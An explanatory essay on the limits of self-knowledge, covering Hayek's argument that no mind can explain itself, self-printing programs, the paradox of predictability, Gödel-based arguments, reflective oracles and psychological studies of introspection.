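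Research on mammals is moving towards combining wiring with other measurements. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. The model uses wiring, the electrical properties of different cell types and recordings of activity. The researchers trained it only on responses to brief displays of drifting stripes, but it also reproduced responses to natural scenes.

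### What complete data is good for

Shiu and colleagues learned more about the fly than Jonas and Kording learned about their chip, even though the chip simulation was better than any simulation of a fly. Shiu and colleagues started with a known input, the taste of sugar, and a known output, the movement of the proboscis, and asked which neurons connect the two. They could then silence 200 neurons one at a time in the simulation, which would be slow in living animals. A complete map makes questions like this quick to answer, and researchers can also use it to rule out explanations that depend on connections the animal does not have.

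A complete wiring diagram does not supply the questions to ask about a system. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model on motion because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. By contrast, the programs that analysed the chip were not given the information that it adds numbers.

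## The argument that no mind is complex enough to explain itself

A fly's brain is much simpler than the brains of the people who map it. People who study the human brain have no such advantage, and Pugh's saying implies that they will therefore fail. The saying gives no argument for this, but Hayek gave one in a 1943 essay, which he reprinted in *The Counter Revolution of Science* (1952). He was writing against behaviourists, who wanted to describe human action without mentioning ideas or purposes. In his view, every mental event, even a plain sensation, is an act of classification by the brain. He thought people could learn the principle of this process, since a machine can classify things too. But he suspected that a classifier must be more complex than anything it classifies, in which case no brain can completely explain how it classifies.

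In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek tried to turn this suspicion into a proof. On the theory in that book, also from 1952, a nerve impulse has no meaning by itself. It gets its significance from the other impulses it sets off, and two sounds seem alike to a listener if they set off the same ones. To explain an event, the brain combines such classes into a model and works out from it what the parts of the event will do together. His argument goes roughly as follows:

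1. To explain something is to classify it, or to build a model of it, which means classifying many elements together.
2. Anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies.
3. So nothing can fully explain an object as complex as itself.
4. A human brain is exactly as complex as itself.
5. So no human brain can fully explain its own workings.

The third step applies to any object as complex as the mind trying to explain it. If the argument works, a woman can't fully explain her sister's equally complex brain either, so the difficulty does not come from a mind trying to explain itself.

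Hayek supported the second premise with a counting argument. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which a classifier sorts it, and the classifier's complexity by the number of classes to which it must respond differently. Suppose a machine in a post office sorts parcels by whether they are heavy, fragile and going abroad. It checks three properties, but these can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so it needs eight different responses. With 20 such properties it would need 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. One of his own examples is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. 500,000,000 pairs of numbers add up to that total and nearly as many add up to the total below it, so the number of different calculations the machine can do is far larger than any number it can show.

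### A practical dualism

Hayek concluded that people will never be able to replace every mental term with a physical one, although he did not believe that minds contain anything non-physical. He called this position a "practical dualism". He argued that each thought is defined by its relations to all the others, so nobody could explain even one in wholly physical terms without explaining them all.

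Lewis, in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, calls this argument "computational" and thinks it fits awkwardly with four paragraphs that Hayek added to the manuscript between 1948 and 1952. In those paragraphs, Hayek wrote that nerve impulses have mental properties only as parts of an organised structure. If this were what prevented a reduction to physics, no explainer could carry one out, however clever. But according to the complexity argument, a more complex brain could fully explain ours, though not itself.

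People can still reach an explanation of the principle. Hayek observed that a physicist may know exactly how waves form and travel and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular wave at a particular place and time. Someone who knows how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed can't say where the hands of an unbuilt clock will point. Hayek thought principle and detail differed in degree. As a model becomes more complex, it covers fewer cases but describes them more closely.

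An explanation of the principle can account for a good deal of mental life. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) shows that Hayek used one to explain purposive behaviour. He took the principle, negative feedback, from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A system with negative feedback measures how far it is from a target and acts to reduce the gap. When a man reaches for a pencil, his brain keeps correcting his hand's movement according to the distance left. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues used the same principle to explain a tremor in which faulty correction makes the patient's hand keep missing its target, first on one side and then on the other. They explained both the successful reach and the tremor without predicting the path of any particular hand.

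Hayek also allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced a brain completely and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine that solves problems nobody has solved before. Yet he wrote that "the whole idea of the mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction". The two claims are compatible only if the machine does the explaining rather than the mind. A person who merely read off its predictions would be like the programmer who simulates a pocket calculator and sees 11 without knowing why. But the people who built the machine would also know the principle, and they would seem to lack only the ability to keep all the details in their heads.

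### Short programs and long strings

The premise that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies is false on most measures of complexity. For example, a program can report whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s by starting at "even" and switching its answer each time it reads a 1. For 10110 it switches three times and ends at "odd". The program is a few lines long and has to store only one bit besides its place in the string, but it correctly classifies strings of a million digits. If the digits came from coin tosses, the shortest description of such a string is almost certainly about as long as the string. The program is therefore simpler than most of the strings it classifies, whether complexity means the number of parts or the length of the shortest description.

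Hayek could reply that he counts only the properties by which the classifier sorts. The long string then has one, being even or odd, while the program has two possible responses. On this measure the classifier is always more complex, but only because he is comparing the number of answers an object receives with the number the classifier could give. The gap disappears if he measures the object and the classifier in the same way. A row of eight switches can be in 2⁸ = 256 states, so a second row of eight has enough states to respond differently to each state of the first. Apart from the machinery that does the copying, the second row needs to be only as complex as the first.

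The premise is easiest to defend if complexity is measured by counting possible states. A device that must respond differently to every state of an object needs at least as many states as the object. Explanations seldom have to meet this demand. An engineer who explains how carrying works in addition treats all the columns alike, and her explanation is useful because it ignores their differences. Hayek held that explanations always concern kinds of events and never cover everything about a particular one. If so, an explainer can be much simpler than the thing explained. But he also regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing, as *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* notes, and so he required a full explanation of a brain to predict its particular states.

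Hayek had another reason for thinking a model-builder must be very complex. He thought it has to represent both how the elements are arranged now and what each would do in many other arrangements. But a short rule can cover all of these arrangements. The rule of the Game of Life takes two or three sentences to state and applies to every possible arrangement of cells.

### A map that contains itself

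Hayek also had an argument that does depend on the mind trying to explain itself. A complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on for ever. The American philosopher Josiah Royce had described a similar regress in 1899. He imagined a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. Because the map must show everything in the country, including itself, it contains a smaller map, which contains a smaller one still. If England is 500 kilometres wide and each map is a thousandth as wide as what it shows, the first map will be 500 metres wide, the second 50 centimetres and the third half a millimetre, and the fourth will be too small to draw. Royce accepted an infinite series of maps, but a brain has no room for an infinite series of pictures.

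In 1943 Hayek described a related paradox, that to explain our own knowledge we would have to know more than we do. A woman who works out why she believes something comes to know more than she did before, without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if she has to explain everything she knows at one moment, including that explanation itself.

The regress starts only if a complete description of something has to contain a separate copy of itself. Programmers have found a way around this, in programs that print their own text. The obvious method fails for much the same reason as Royce's map. The command `print("hello")` is longer than the word it prints, so a program that quoted all of its own text would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to store part of the program and use the stored text twice, as in this example in the language Python:

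```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

It works in three steps:

1. The first line stores a piece of text under the name `a`. The text is an exact copy of the second line.
2. The second line prints `a =` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which the command `repr` adds. This reproduces the first line.
3. The second line then prints the stored text again, without quotation marks. This reproduces the second line.

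The output matches the program character for character. The same words appear once as instructions, which the computer runs, and once as data, which it only copies. The stored text contains the name `a`, and the program produces the rest by quoting, so the text does not have to contain itself.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that could build a copy of itself. One part, the constructor, builds whatever a coded tape describes. Another part copies tapes without interpreting them. If the tape describes the whole machine apart from the tape, the constructor can follow it to build a new machine, and the copier can then make a second tape to go inside. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, both copying it and following it to make proteins. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* points out that such designs have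 a drawback, since every new ability has to appear in both the working parts and the description. An advantage is that a change made only to the description will appear in the working parts of the next copy.

The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a more general result in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. It implies that for any job a program can do with a text, some program does that job with its own text. A program can count its own letters, for example, or search itself for a certain word. An interpreter, a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions, can even run a copy of itself. This is slow, because if an interpreter needs 100 steps for each step of the program it reads, a program run through two interpreters needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps for each of its own. But the outer interpreter is no more complex than the inner one, and it carries out every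 step correctly.

These programs refute the claim that nothing can contain or process a complete description of itself. They don't show that a mind can explain itself, because printing a text takes no understanding, just as a technician can list every transistor on a chip without learning that the chip adds. A self-printing program also reproduces only its fixed text, not the contents of the computer's memory, which change as it runs.

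### What a memory has no room for

A memory cannot hold a separate, full record of its own state. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If *r* of those bits are used for the record, the record can take only 2ʳ forms. In a four-bit memory with a three-bit record, 16 states have to share 8 forms, so at least two states have the same record, and nobody could tell from it which of them the memory was in. If the record used all four bits, the memory would have no room for anything else.

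This argument assumes that the bits can vary independently. If the last four bits of a byte always copy the first four, the byte has only 16 possible states, and four bits are enough to record any of them. The self-printing program relies on this kind of redundancy, since its second line repeats what the first line stores. Brains are probably somewhat redundant too, but nobody knows how far one could compress a record of a brain's state.

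A brain's wiring changes more slowly than its activity, but it may still be too much for the brain to store. A fly's brain has 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Identifying one neuron takes 17 bits, so a list of where each synapse leads would take about 850 million bits. If the fly stores memories only in the strengths of its synapses, and each synapse can have 32 distinguishable strengths (5 bits), it has room for 250 million bits. The 5-bit figure is an assumption, and a more efficient code would shorten the list. But even the full list is only about 106 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

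In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved a related theorem about an observer who is part of the system she is measuring. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states it, at least two states of the whole system must leave the observer in the same state. Whatever she has found out is part of her own state, so she cannot tell the two apart. Outside quantum physics, this is because she has fewer independent ways to vary than the system that contains her. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem for quantum measurements too, but rejects Breuer's further claim about which kinds of quantum state an observer can distinguish. The theorem guarantees only one pair of indistinguishable states, and the difference between them may not matter to someone who wants to know how the observer works.

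Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that no observer can perfectly observe even its own state. To observe a property perfectly, the observer must be certain to answer "yes" whenever the property is present, whatever state the observed system is in, and for many properties it must also be certain to answer "no" when the property is absent. Physiologists have explained digestion without meeting this standard. Hayek occasionally compared his own limit to Kurt Gödel's theorems in logic, but Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, regards the connection as an analogy or a metaphor.

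### Many brains and their notes

The memory argument applies to a record that a system keeps inside itself, but scientists keep their records in notebooks and on disks, and thousands of them work on the brain together. A large group of researchers, with its libraries and computers, is presumably more complex than one brain. On Hayek's own premises, the group could then explain a brain, although it could not fully explain itself.

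Hayek could answer from his economics, since he argues in *The Counter Revolution of Science* that the practical knowledge scattered among the members of a society never exists as a whole in any one mind. A full account of the brain might be scattered in the same way, and if nobody could take it all in, it is not obvious that anybody would understand the brain.

How much this matters depends on what the account contains. A researcher doesn't need to take in a list of every synapse, because she can look up the ones that interest her. If the account is a principle, she may be able to learn all of it. She can also learn it from other people's brains and apply it to her own, just as a doctor knows how her liver works without having examined it. She will miss whatever is peculiar to her own brain, but a colleague with a scanner could look for that.

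Notes and colleagues do not remove the memory limit entirely. Two people with equal memories could not each hold a full record of the other's memory and still have room to think about anything else. With a large enough disk, they could store a record of the state of both brains a minute earlier, but they still couldn't store a separate record of both brains and the disk.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that studying someone else doesn't avoid the problem. They start from the idea that every meaningful measurement needs a standard of comparison, such as a metre stick, and that an observer's standards must physically exist. Any standard of interest has more parts than the number of bits it can read, so it can't read enough to count its own parts. Adding a supervising part doesn't help, because the supervisor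 can't fully determine what the other parts are able to observe. One system can't determine this about another either, because it has access only to the boundary between them. For systems outside quantum physics, the result follows from Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can settle what the box computes. The researchers conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory".

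That conclusion is stronger than their proof supports. If testing a system from outside can never reveal what it computes, an engineer can't be certain what a pocket calculator computes, because it might give a wrong answer to a sum nobody has tried. But she can open the case, find the circuits that carry digits, and predict what will happen if she cuts a wire. Her account could be incomplete, as any account of a physical thing could, but that does not make it a confabulation. People's accounts of themselves may often be confabulations, but psychologists have to establish this by checking the accounts against what happened.

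### The self-studying brain

Battaglia, Servajean and Friston, in *The paradox of the self-studying brain* (2025), present a version of the puzzle in which complexity plays little part. They trace it to the fact that people study everything else by perception but study themselves by introspection as well. A neuroscientist can measure her own height in the same way as a colleague's. But her evidence that he is conscious comes from his behaviour and brain scans, while her evidence that she is conscious comes from introspection. The paper suggests that the hypothesis that someone is conscious has two versions, a physical one that only perception can support and an introspective one that only introspection can support. If these are really one hypothesis, evidence for either version should also support the other, and the paradox is that, in the paper's view, it does not.

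They also describe some practical obstacles. A surgeon cannot operate on the part of her own brain that moves the scalpel, and nobody can hear the cells firing in their own auditory cortex. But the surgeon can ask someone else to operate, and a person can look at a recording of their auditory cortex on a screen.

The division between perception and introspection is a more serious problem for anyone who studies experience. Battaglia and colleagues recommend the biologist Francisco Varela's method, in which researchers use people's careful reports of their experience to interpret brain recordings, and use the recordings to refine the reports. They also suggest testing whether magnetic stimulation of the brain changes how the two kinds of evidence interact. These methods may show which brain states accompany which reports, but researchers would still have to decide how far to trust the reports.

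Understanding is easier to study because it is a capacity, and people can test their own capacities as they would anyone else's. A mechanic who wonders how well she understands engines can try to repair an unfamiliar one and let her colleagues judge the result.

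## Why a system cannot always predict itself

A larger disk may help a system whose memory is too small to hold a full record of itself, but no amount of memory or speed removes another limit on self-knowledge. When a prediction can influence the event it is about, there may be no correct prediction to make.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The usual version involves an intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. In a deterministic world, the laws and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later, so this intelligence could predict the whole future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if the intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a box wired to flash a green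 light if the prediction is red and a red light if the prediction is green. Such a box is easy to build, and determinism does not rule it out.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot fully predict itself. In the 1960s Donald MacKay noted that a prediction of a person's choice can become false because the person learns of it. In 1965 Michael Scriven used contrary behaviour to argue for an "essential unpredictability" in human beings. The box of lights is just as contrary as any person, so his argument does not apply only to humans.

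### A device that does the opposite

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the debate in 2010 with a very simple version, which Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes. A forecaster knows the laws, the state of the world and the wiring of the device, and has unlimited computing power. At 11:59 she must type her prediction *P*, either 0 or 1, into the device. At noon the device shows its output *A*, which is

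*A* = 1 − *P*.

Her prediction is correct only if *P* = *A*, so she needs a *P* that equals 1 − *P*. The only such number is ½, which the device does not accept. If she types 0, the device shows 1, and if she types 1, it shows 0.

This does not make the outcome uncertain. Suppose the forecaster is a computer that types 0 whenever it can't find a prediction that would come true. The device will then show 1. The computer can work this out as well as anyone, but if it typed 1, the device would show 0.

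A second forecaster, who watches through a window and writes in a notebook, can predict the result. She works out that the computer will type 0 and the device will show 1, so she writes down 1. Rummens and Cuypers place this observer outside the universe so that she cannot influence anything in it. For a box on a table, keeping the notebook closed is enough to stop her prediction from affecting the result.

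They explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the starting conditions fix both *P* and *A*. The observer's own prediction is a third number, which she is free to set equal to *A*. The computer has no third number to set, so *P* = *A* is an extra equation on two numbers that are already fixed, and it may or may not hold. If an engineer rewires the device so that *A* = *P*, the device will match whatever the computer types, and both predictions will be correct.

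People rarely defy predictions as reliably as the device does. In Takács's example, a diner hears a friend predict that he will order paella and orders something else to prove the friend wrong. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people more often defy a prediction for a reason, such as discovering that somebody is using it to manipulate them. In such cases, whether a forecaster can reveal a prediction without making it false depends on what else the person knows.

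### What goes wrong

Rummens and Cuypers trace the failure to the forecaster's being an embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts. Its predictions are physical events with effects. But Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a physical prediction can still be correct. The computer can store the right answer in its memory, and it makes the answer false only by revealing it.

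Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks this does not explain why a perfectly informed predictor inside the world cannot coexist with a working device that reads its predictions. Ismael's explanation is that no such predictor could be perfectly informed. Past events fix a future event only if nothing else interferes, and a predictor inside the world could keep collecting facts forever without learning that it had them all. Dorst prefers the explanation that the predictor could not know the laws. On the view he defends, laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the device has yet to do.

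Neither explanation seems necessary for the box on the table. Somebody might unplug it before noon, as Ismael's argument allows, but any prediction carries that kind of risk. In the case with the default, the computer knows the wiring and its own rule, and correctly works out that the device will show 1. It fails only at typing in the number that will appear.

Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács supports, traces the paradox to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever on that input. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that submits its own text to the first, runs for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". The first program's answer about the second would be wrong in either case.

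The second program uses the same trick as the device, but the device has to give its output at noon. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the halting problem arises only when there is no time limit. He imagines simulating an immortal man to find out whether the man will ever say "abibliophobia". If the man hasn't said it after a thousand simulated years, he still might later, but the simulation can show what he will say on any particular date. Rummens replies to Gijsbers that some examples of the paradox are fully decidable. Takács answers that once a prediction affects the device, the forecaster and the device form a single system, so the forecaster has to predict itself. That is true of the computer at the keyboard, but its default rule lets it predict both itself and the device.

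Syrakos himself thinks the instructions are confused. He imagines a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots near the last one. If the block is in the near slot, the last domino leans on it and stays up, but if the block is in the far slot, the domino falls. Someone topples the first domino and asks a forecaster to predict what the last one will do. The forecaster has to answer by putting the block in the near slot for "it will fall" or in the far slot for "it will stand". Without the word "predict", the request is to put the block where it holds the domino up and have the domino fall, or to put it out of the way and have the domino stand, and nobody would expect knowledge of physics to help with that.

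A computer that simulates itself cannot meet the same request either. Syrakos imagines one in a sealed room with the dominoes and a mechanical arm for moving the block. The computer simulates everything in the room up to the moment when its own arm will move, but it cannot go further because the arm's movement depends on the simulation's result. If it assumes that the domino will fall, the simulated arm puts the block in the near slot and the domino stays standing. If it then assumes that the domino will stay standing, the simulated domino falls, and further attempts keep alternating between the two results.

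In a review of Syrakos's paper, Dzhafarov disagrees with its main point. He compares the paradox to the Liar, the sentence that is true if it is false, but doesn't think the comparison fully captures it. He says that a demon that knows it can go against any prediction about itself would suffer from "predictive paralysis".

Syrakos's account is the simplest, and it fits Rummens and Cuypers's equations well. The forecaster fails because no *P* satisfies the requirement. Its prediction is part of that requirement because the forecaster is embedded in the world it predicts. None of this shows that a deterministic world has more than one possible future.

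### Finding out a decision before it is made

The device defeats only predictions that it receives. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks more generally whether anyone could always find out a decision before the decider does, even without telling the decider. He defines a decider as anything that answers yes-or-no questions by steps a computer could simulate. If deciders have no time limit, the halting problem shows that nobody can always tell whether they will decide at all. Lloyd therefore sets a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as no. His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time.

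His proof adapts a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. We can number all the deciders and all the questions, and write each decider's answers in a row, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table shows how the first few rows might begin.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decider 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
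| Decider 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Decider 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| Contrarian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that some general method could work out any entry in the table within the time limit. The argument then runs:

1. A programmer could use the method to build a contrarian. Given question 1, it works out decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. Given question 2, it does the same with decider 2, and so on down the diagonal.
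2. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrarian also answers within the limit.
3. The table lists every decider that answers within the limit, so the contrarian must have a row of its own.
4. But the contrarian differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and from every other decider somewhere. It can't be in the table.

So any general method of finding out what deciders will decide must sometimes take more steps than the decider does.

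This limit applies only sometimes, because many decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling he might order anything, while his wife knew he would have the half plate of chile rellenos. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes a program he wrote that invited people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. The program guessed the next key correctly about 70% of the time by looking for crude patterns in their earlier presses.

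Aaronson also points out that Lloyd's theorem does little to rule out prediction by an outsider. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict his choices. The theorem also applies to the number of steps, not the number of seconds. If Bob takes a million steps to decide and Alice takes two million to simulate him on a computer ten times as fast, she will have the answer in a fifth of the time. She has to keep it from Bob until he has decided, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. Aaronson thinks that if she could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the predictions in advance would.

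Bob himself cannot gain time this way, because he has only his own brain to run the simulation on. If he begins every decision by predicting it, the decision he has to predict also begins with a prediction. The predictions never end, and he never considers the menu. Lloyd thinks people feel free because they can't know a decision until they have gone through the process of making it, and until then it feels open.

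Lloyd's theorem is about all deciders together and does not identify which of them are hard to predict. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns individual systems. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, contrast it with astronomy, where an astronomer can work out a planet's orbit without following its molecules. Wolfram holds that some systems allow no such shortcut and that predicting them requires simulating them in nearly full detail. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye have proposed a definition for calculations that produce a sequence of results. Roughly, finding the thousandth result is irreducible if every efficient method must also compute the 999 before it.

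The glider in the Game of Life does allow a shortcut. One of Wolfram's favourite examples, Rule 30, does not appear to. It starts with a single 1 in a row of 0s. Each new digit depends on the three digits above it, and is the exclusive-or of the left one with the result of "middle or right". The first five rows, without the surrounding 0s, are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
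1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and soon looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize to anyone who could settle whether finding the *n*th digit in that column always takes at least about *n* steps. His idea is weaker than Lloyd's theorem in that irreducibility is easy to suspect but very hard to prove. Wolfram only suspects that human behaviour is irreducible too.

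If he is right, nobody will find a quick formula for predicting what a person does next, but we may still be able to explain how people work. The rule behind the five rows fits in one sentence, and someone who knows it can explain why each digit is 0 or 1.

Krumm and Müller imagine scanning the flat of a cook called John, who makes a Canadian omelette on mornings when he remembers his late wife. A computer locked in a safe then simulates the flat and gets the answer "omelette", either before or after breakfast. They argue that the prediction should trouble John equally in both cases, and they doubt that speed matters to whether a decision is somebody's own. In their view, John should ask whether the computer could have got the answer without simulating something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the results of any program must usually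 go through the program's own steps, but they have not proved it.

### What Gödel and Tarski ruled out

Popper based part of his argument on the work of Kurt Gödel, whose theorems often appear in arguments that no mind can understand itself. The theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. Gödel's second theorem, from 1931, states that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The proof goes roughly as follows:

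1. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly if the system contains no proof of G.
2. A consistent system can't prove G. If it did, it could also check that proof, and so prove that G is false.
3. The reasoning in step 2 can be carried out inside the system. The system therefore proves that *if* it is consistent, G is true.
4. If it also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, which step 2 rules out.

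Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the same decade, is about truth rather than proof. No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, a logician could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, which is the same contradiction as *P* = 1 − *P*.

Neither theorem prevents a system from describing its own workings, and Gödel's proof depends on such a description. He assigned numbers to symbols, sentences and proofs so that arithmetic could define exactly what counts as one of its own proofs, and step 3 uses that definition. Programs that print their own code are a simpler example of self-description. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. To prove that arithmetic is consistent, mathematicians use assumptions from outside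 it.

Popper asked whether a computer could predict its later answer to a question about its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could refuse mathematical questions by printing an error message, which would be very easy to predict.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's work shows that minds are not machines. For any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, there is a sentence that the machine can't prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. So the mathematician is not that machine, or any other. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books.

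The standard objection, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the mathematician sees only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent. By step 3, the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she would need to know that the machine is consistent, and she might have no way of telling if it were as complicated as her own mathematical reasoning. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion that perhaps she is a machine but can't both know which one she is and prove that it makes no mistakes.

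C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everybody else can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction, but nobody concludes that Lucas's mind works differently from theirs.

### A forecast of one half

The equation *P* = 1 − *P* has the solution *P* = 0.5, and a forecaster can use it if the device accepts probabilities. The device could be rebuilt so that she types *p*, her probability that it will show 1, and it then shows 1 with probability 1 − *p*. If she types 0.9, it shows 1 in a tenth of trials. If she types 0.2, it shows 1 in four fifths of them. If she types 0.5, it shows 1 in half of them, so her forecast is right even though she revealed it to a device designed to counter it.

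Herbert Simon used similar reasoning in 1954 to show that a pollster can publish a correct forecast even when voters react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 59% of the vote if there were no forecast, but loses half a percentage point for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the pollster publishes 59%, she loses 4.5 points and gets 54.5%. If he publishes 56%, she loses 3 points and gets 56%, so the forecast is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the result changes continuously with the forecast. At a forecast of 0% the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

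An engineer can still defeat the forecaster by giving the device a sharp threshold. Suppose it shows 1 whenever *p* is 0.5 or less, and 0 whenever *p* is more. A forecast of 0.5 then produces a 1 every time, and no other forecast is right either, because the actual chance of a 1 drops from 100% to zero at the threshold without ever equalling *p*.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to deal with such thresholds using a reflective oracle, an imagined device that programs can query about the behavior of programs, including those that query the oracle themselves. A contrarian program might query the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than one half and no if it is less. If the probability is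 exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

Three cases need checking:

- If the program were more likely to output 1 than 0, the oracle would always answer yes. The program would then always output 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If it were less likely to output 1, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. This is also a contradiction.
- If it outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the oracle may answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 the other half of the time, as required.

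Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. This only partly solves the problem, because the probability is correct but the program still does the opposite of each answer it receives. No computer can be a reflective oracle, although one can approximate it.

Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities day by day. A computer can run it, though far too slowly for practical use. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out false. The method sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

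Traders could bet each day on a new contrarian statement, which is true exactly if its price that day is below 0.5. At a price of 0.4, the statement is true, and a trader who buys a share makes 0.6. At 0.6, it is false, and a trader who sells a share makes 0.6. If prices kept returning to values like these, traders could profit for ever. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the prices therefore approach 0.5. A trader who could react to the last decimal place might still profit from tiny differences above or below 0.5, but the method allows only traders whose orders change smoothly with the price. The method can therefore learn its own probabilities approximately but can't always determine whether they are above or below an exact value.

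### Understanding the contrarian

Nobody needs probabilities to understand the original device. An engineer can explain it with the equation *A* = 1 − *P* and point to the part that reverses the signal. She knows that if she removes that part, the device will agree with every prediction. She can also prove in two lines that no prediction typed into the original device will ever be right.

When she explained the pocket calculator, she might not have known its answer because the sum was too long to work out. Here she has no long calculation to do, and a faster computer would not help. She understands the device completely, but she cannot type in a correct prediction.

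The same could be true of a person. A woman who defies every prediction she hears, including her own, can't correctly predict what she will order for dinner. She may still know exactly why she can't, and a friend who knows her well can predict her order as long as he keeps the prediction from her until she has ordered.

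## What people can learn about their own thinking by introspection

A woman who knows why she defies every prediction may have worked out the reason by watching what she does, as her friend did, or she may feel that she can see it by looking inward. If introspection did reveal such reasons, it would be a quick way to study thinking without microscopes or maps of the brain. Psychologists have tested introspection by comparing the reasons people give with what actually influenced them.

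### Contents and processes

When people are asked for their mother's maiden name, they usually answer at once. If asked how they came up with it, they will probably say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take this example from the psychologist George Miller. It illustrates the difference between the contents of a person's thought, such as what she is picturing, feeling or planning, and the processes that produce them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about the contents of their own minds that nobody else knows, but doubt that people have direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

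People easily mistake the contents of their thinking for the process behind it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes the psychologist Peter White's complaint that nobody had properly distinguished mental processes from their products. The distinction is hard to draw partly because it depends on the level of description. A woman who added 27 and 48, for example, could report carrying the one but not how "fifteen" came to mind as the sum of 7 and 8, although both are processes.

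### The stockings on the right

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

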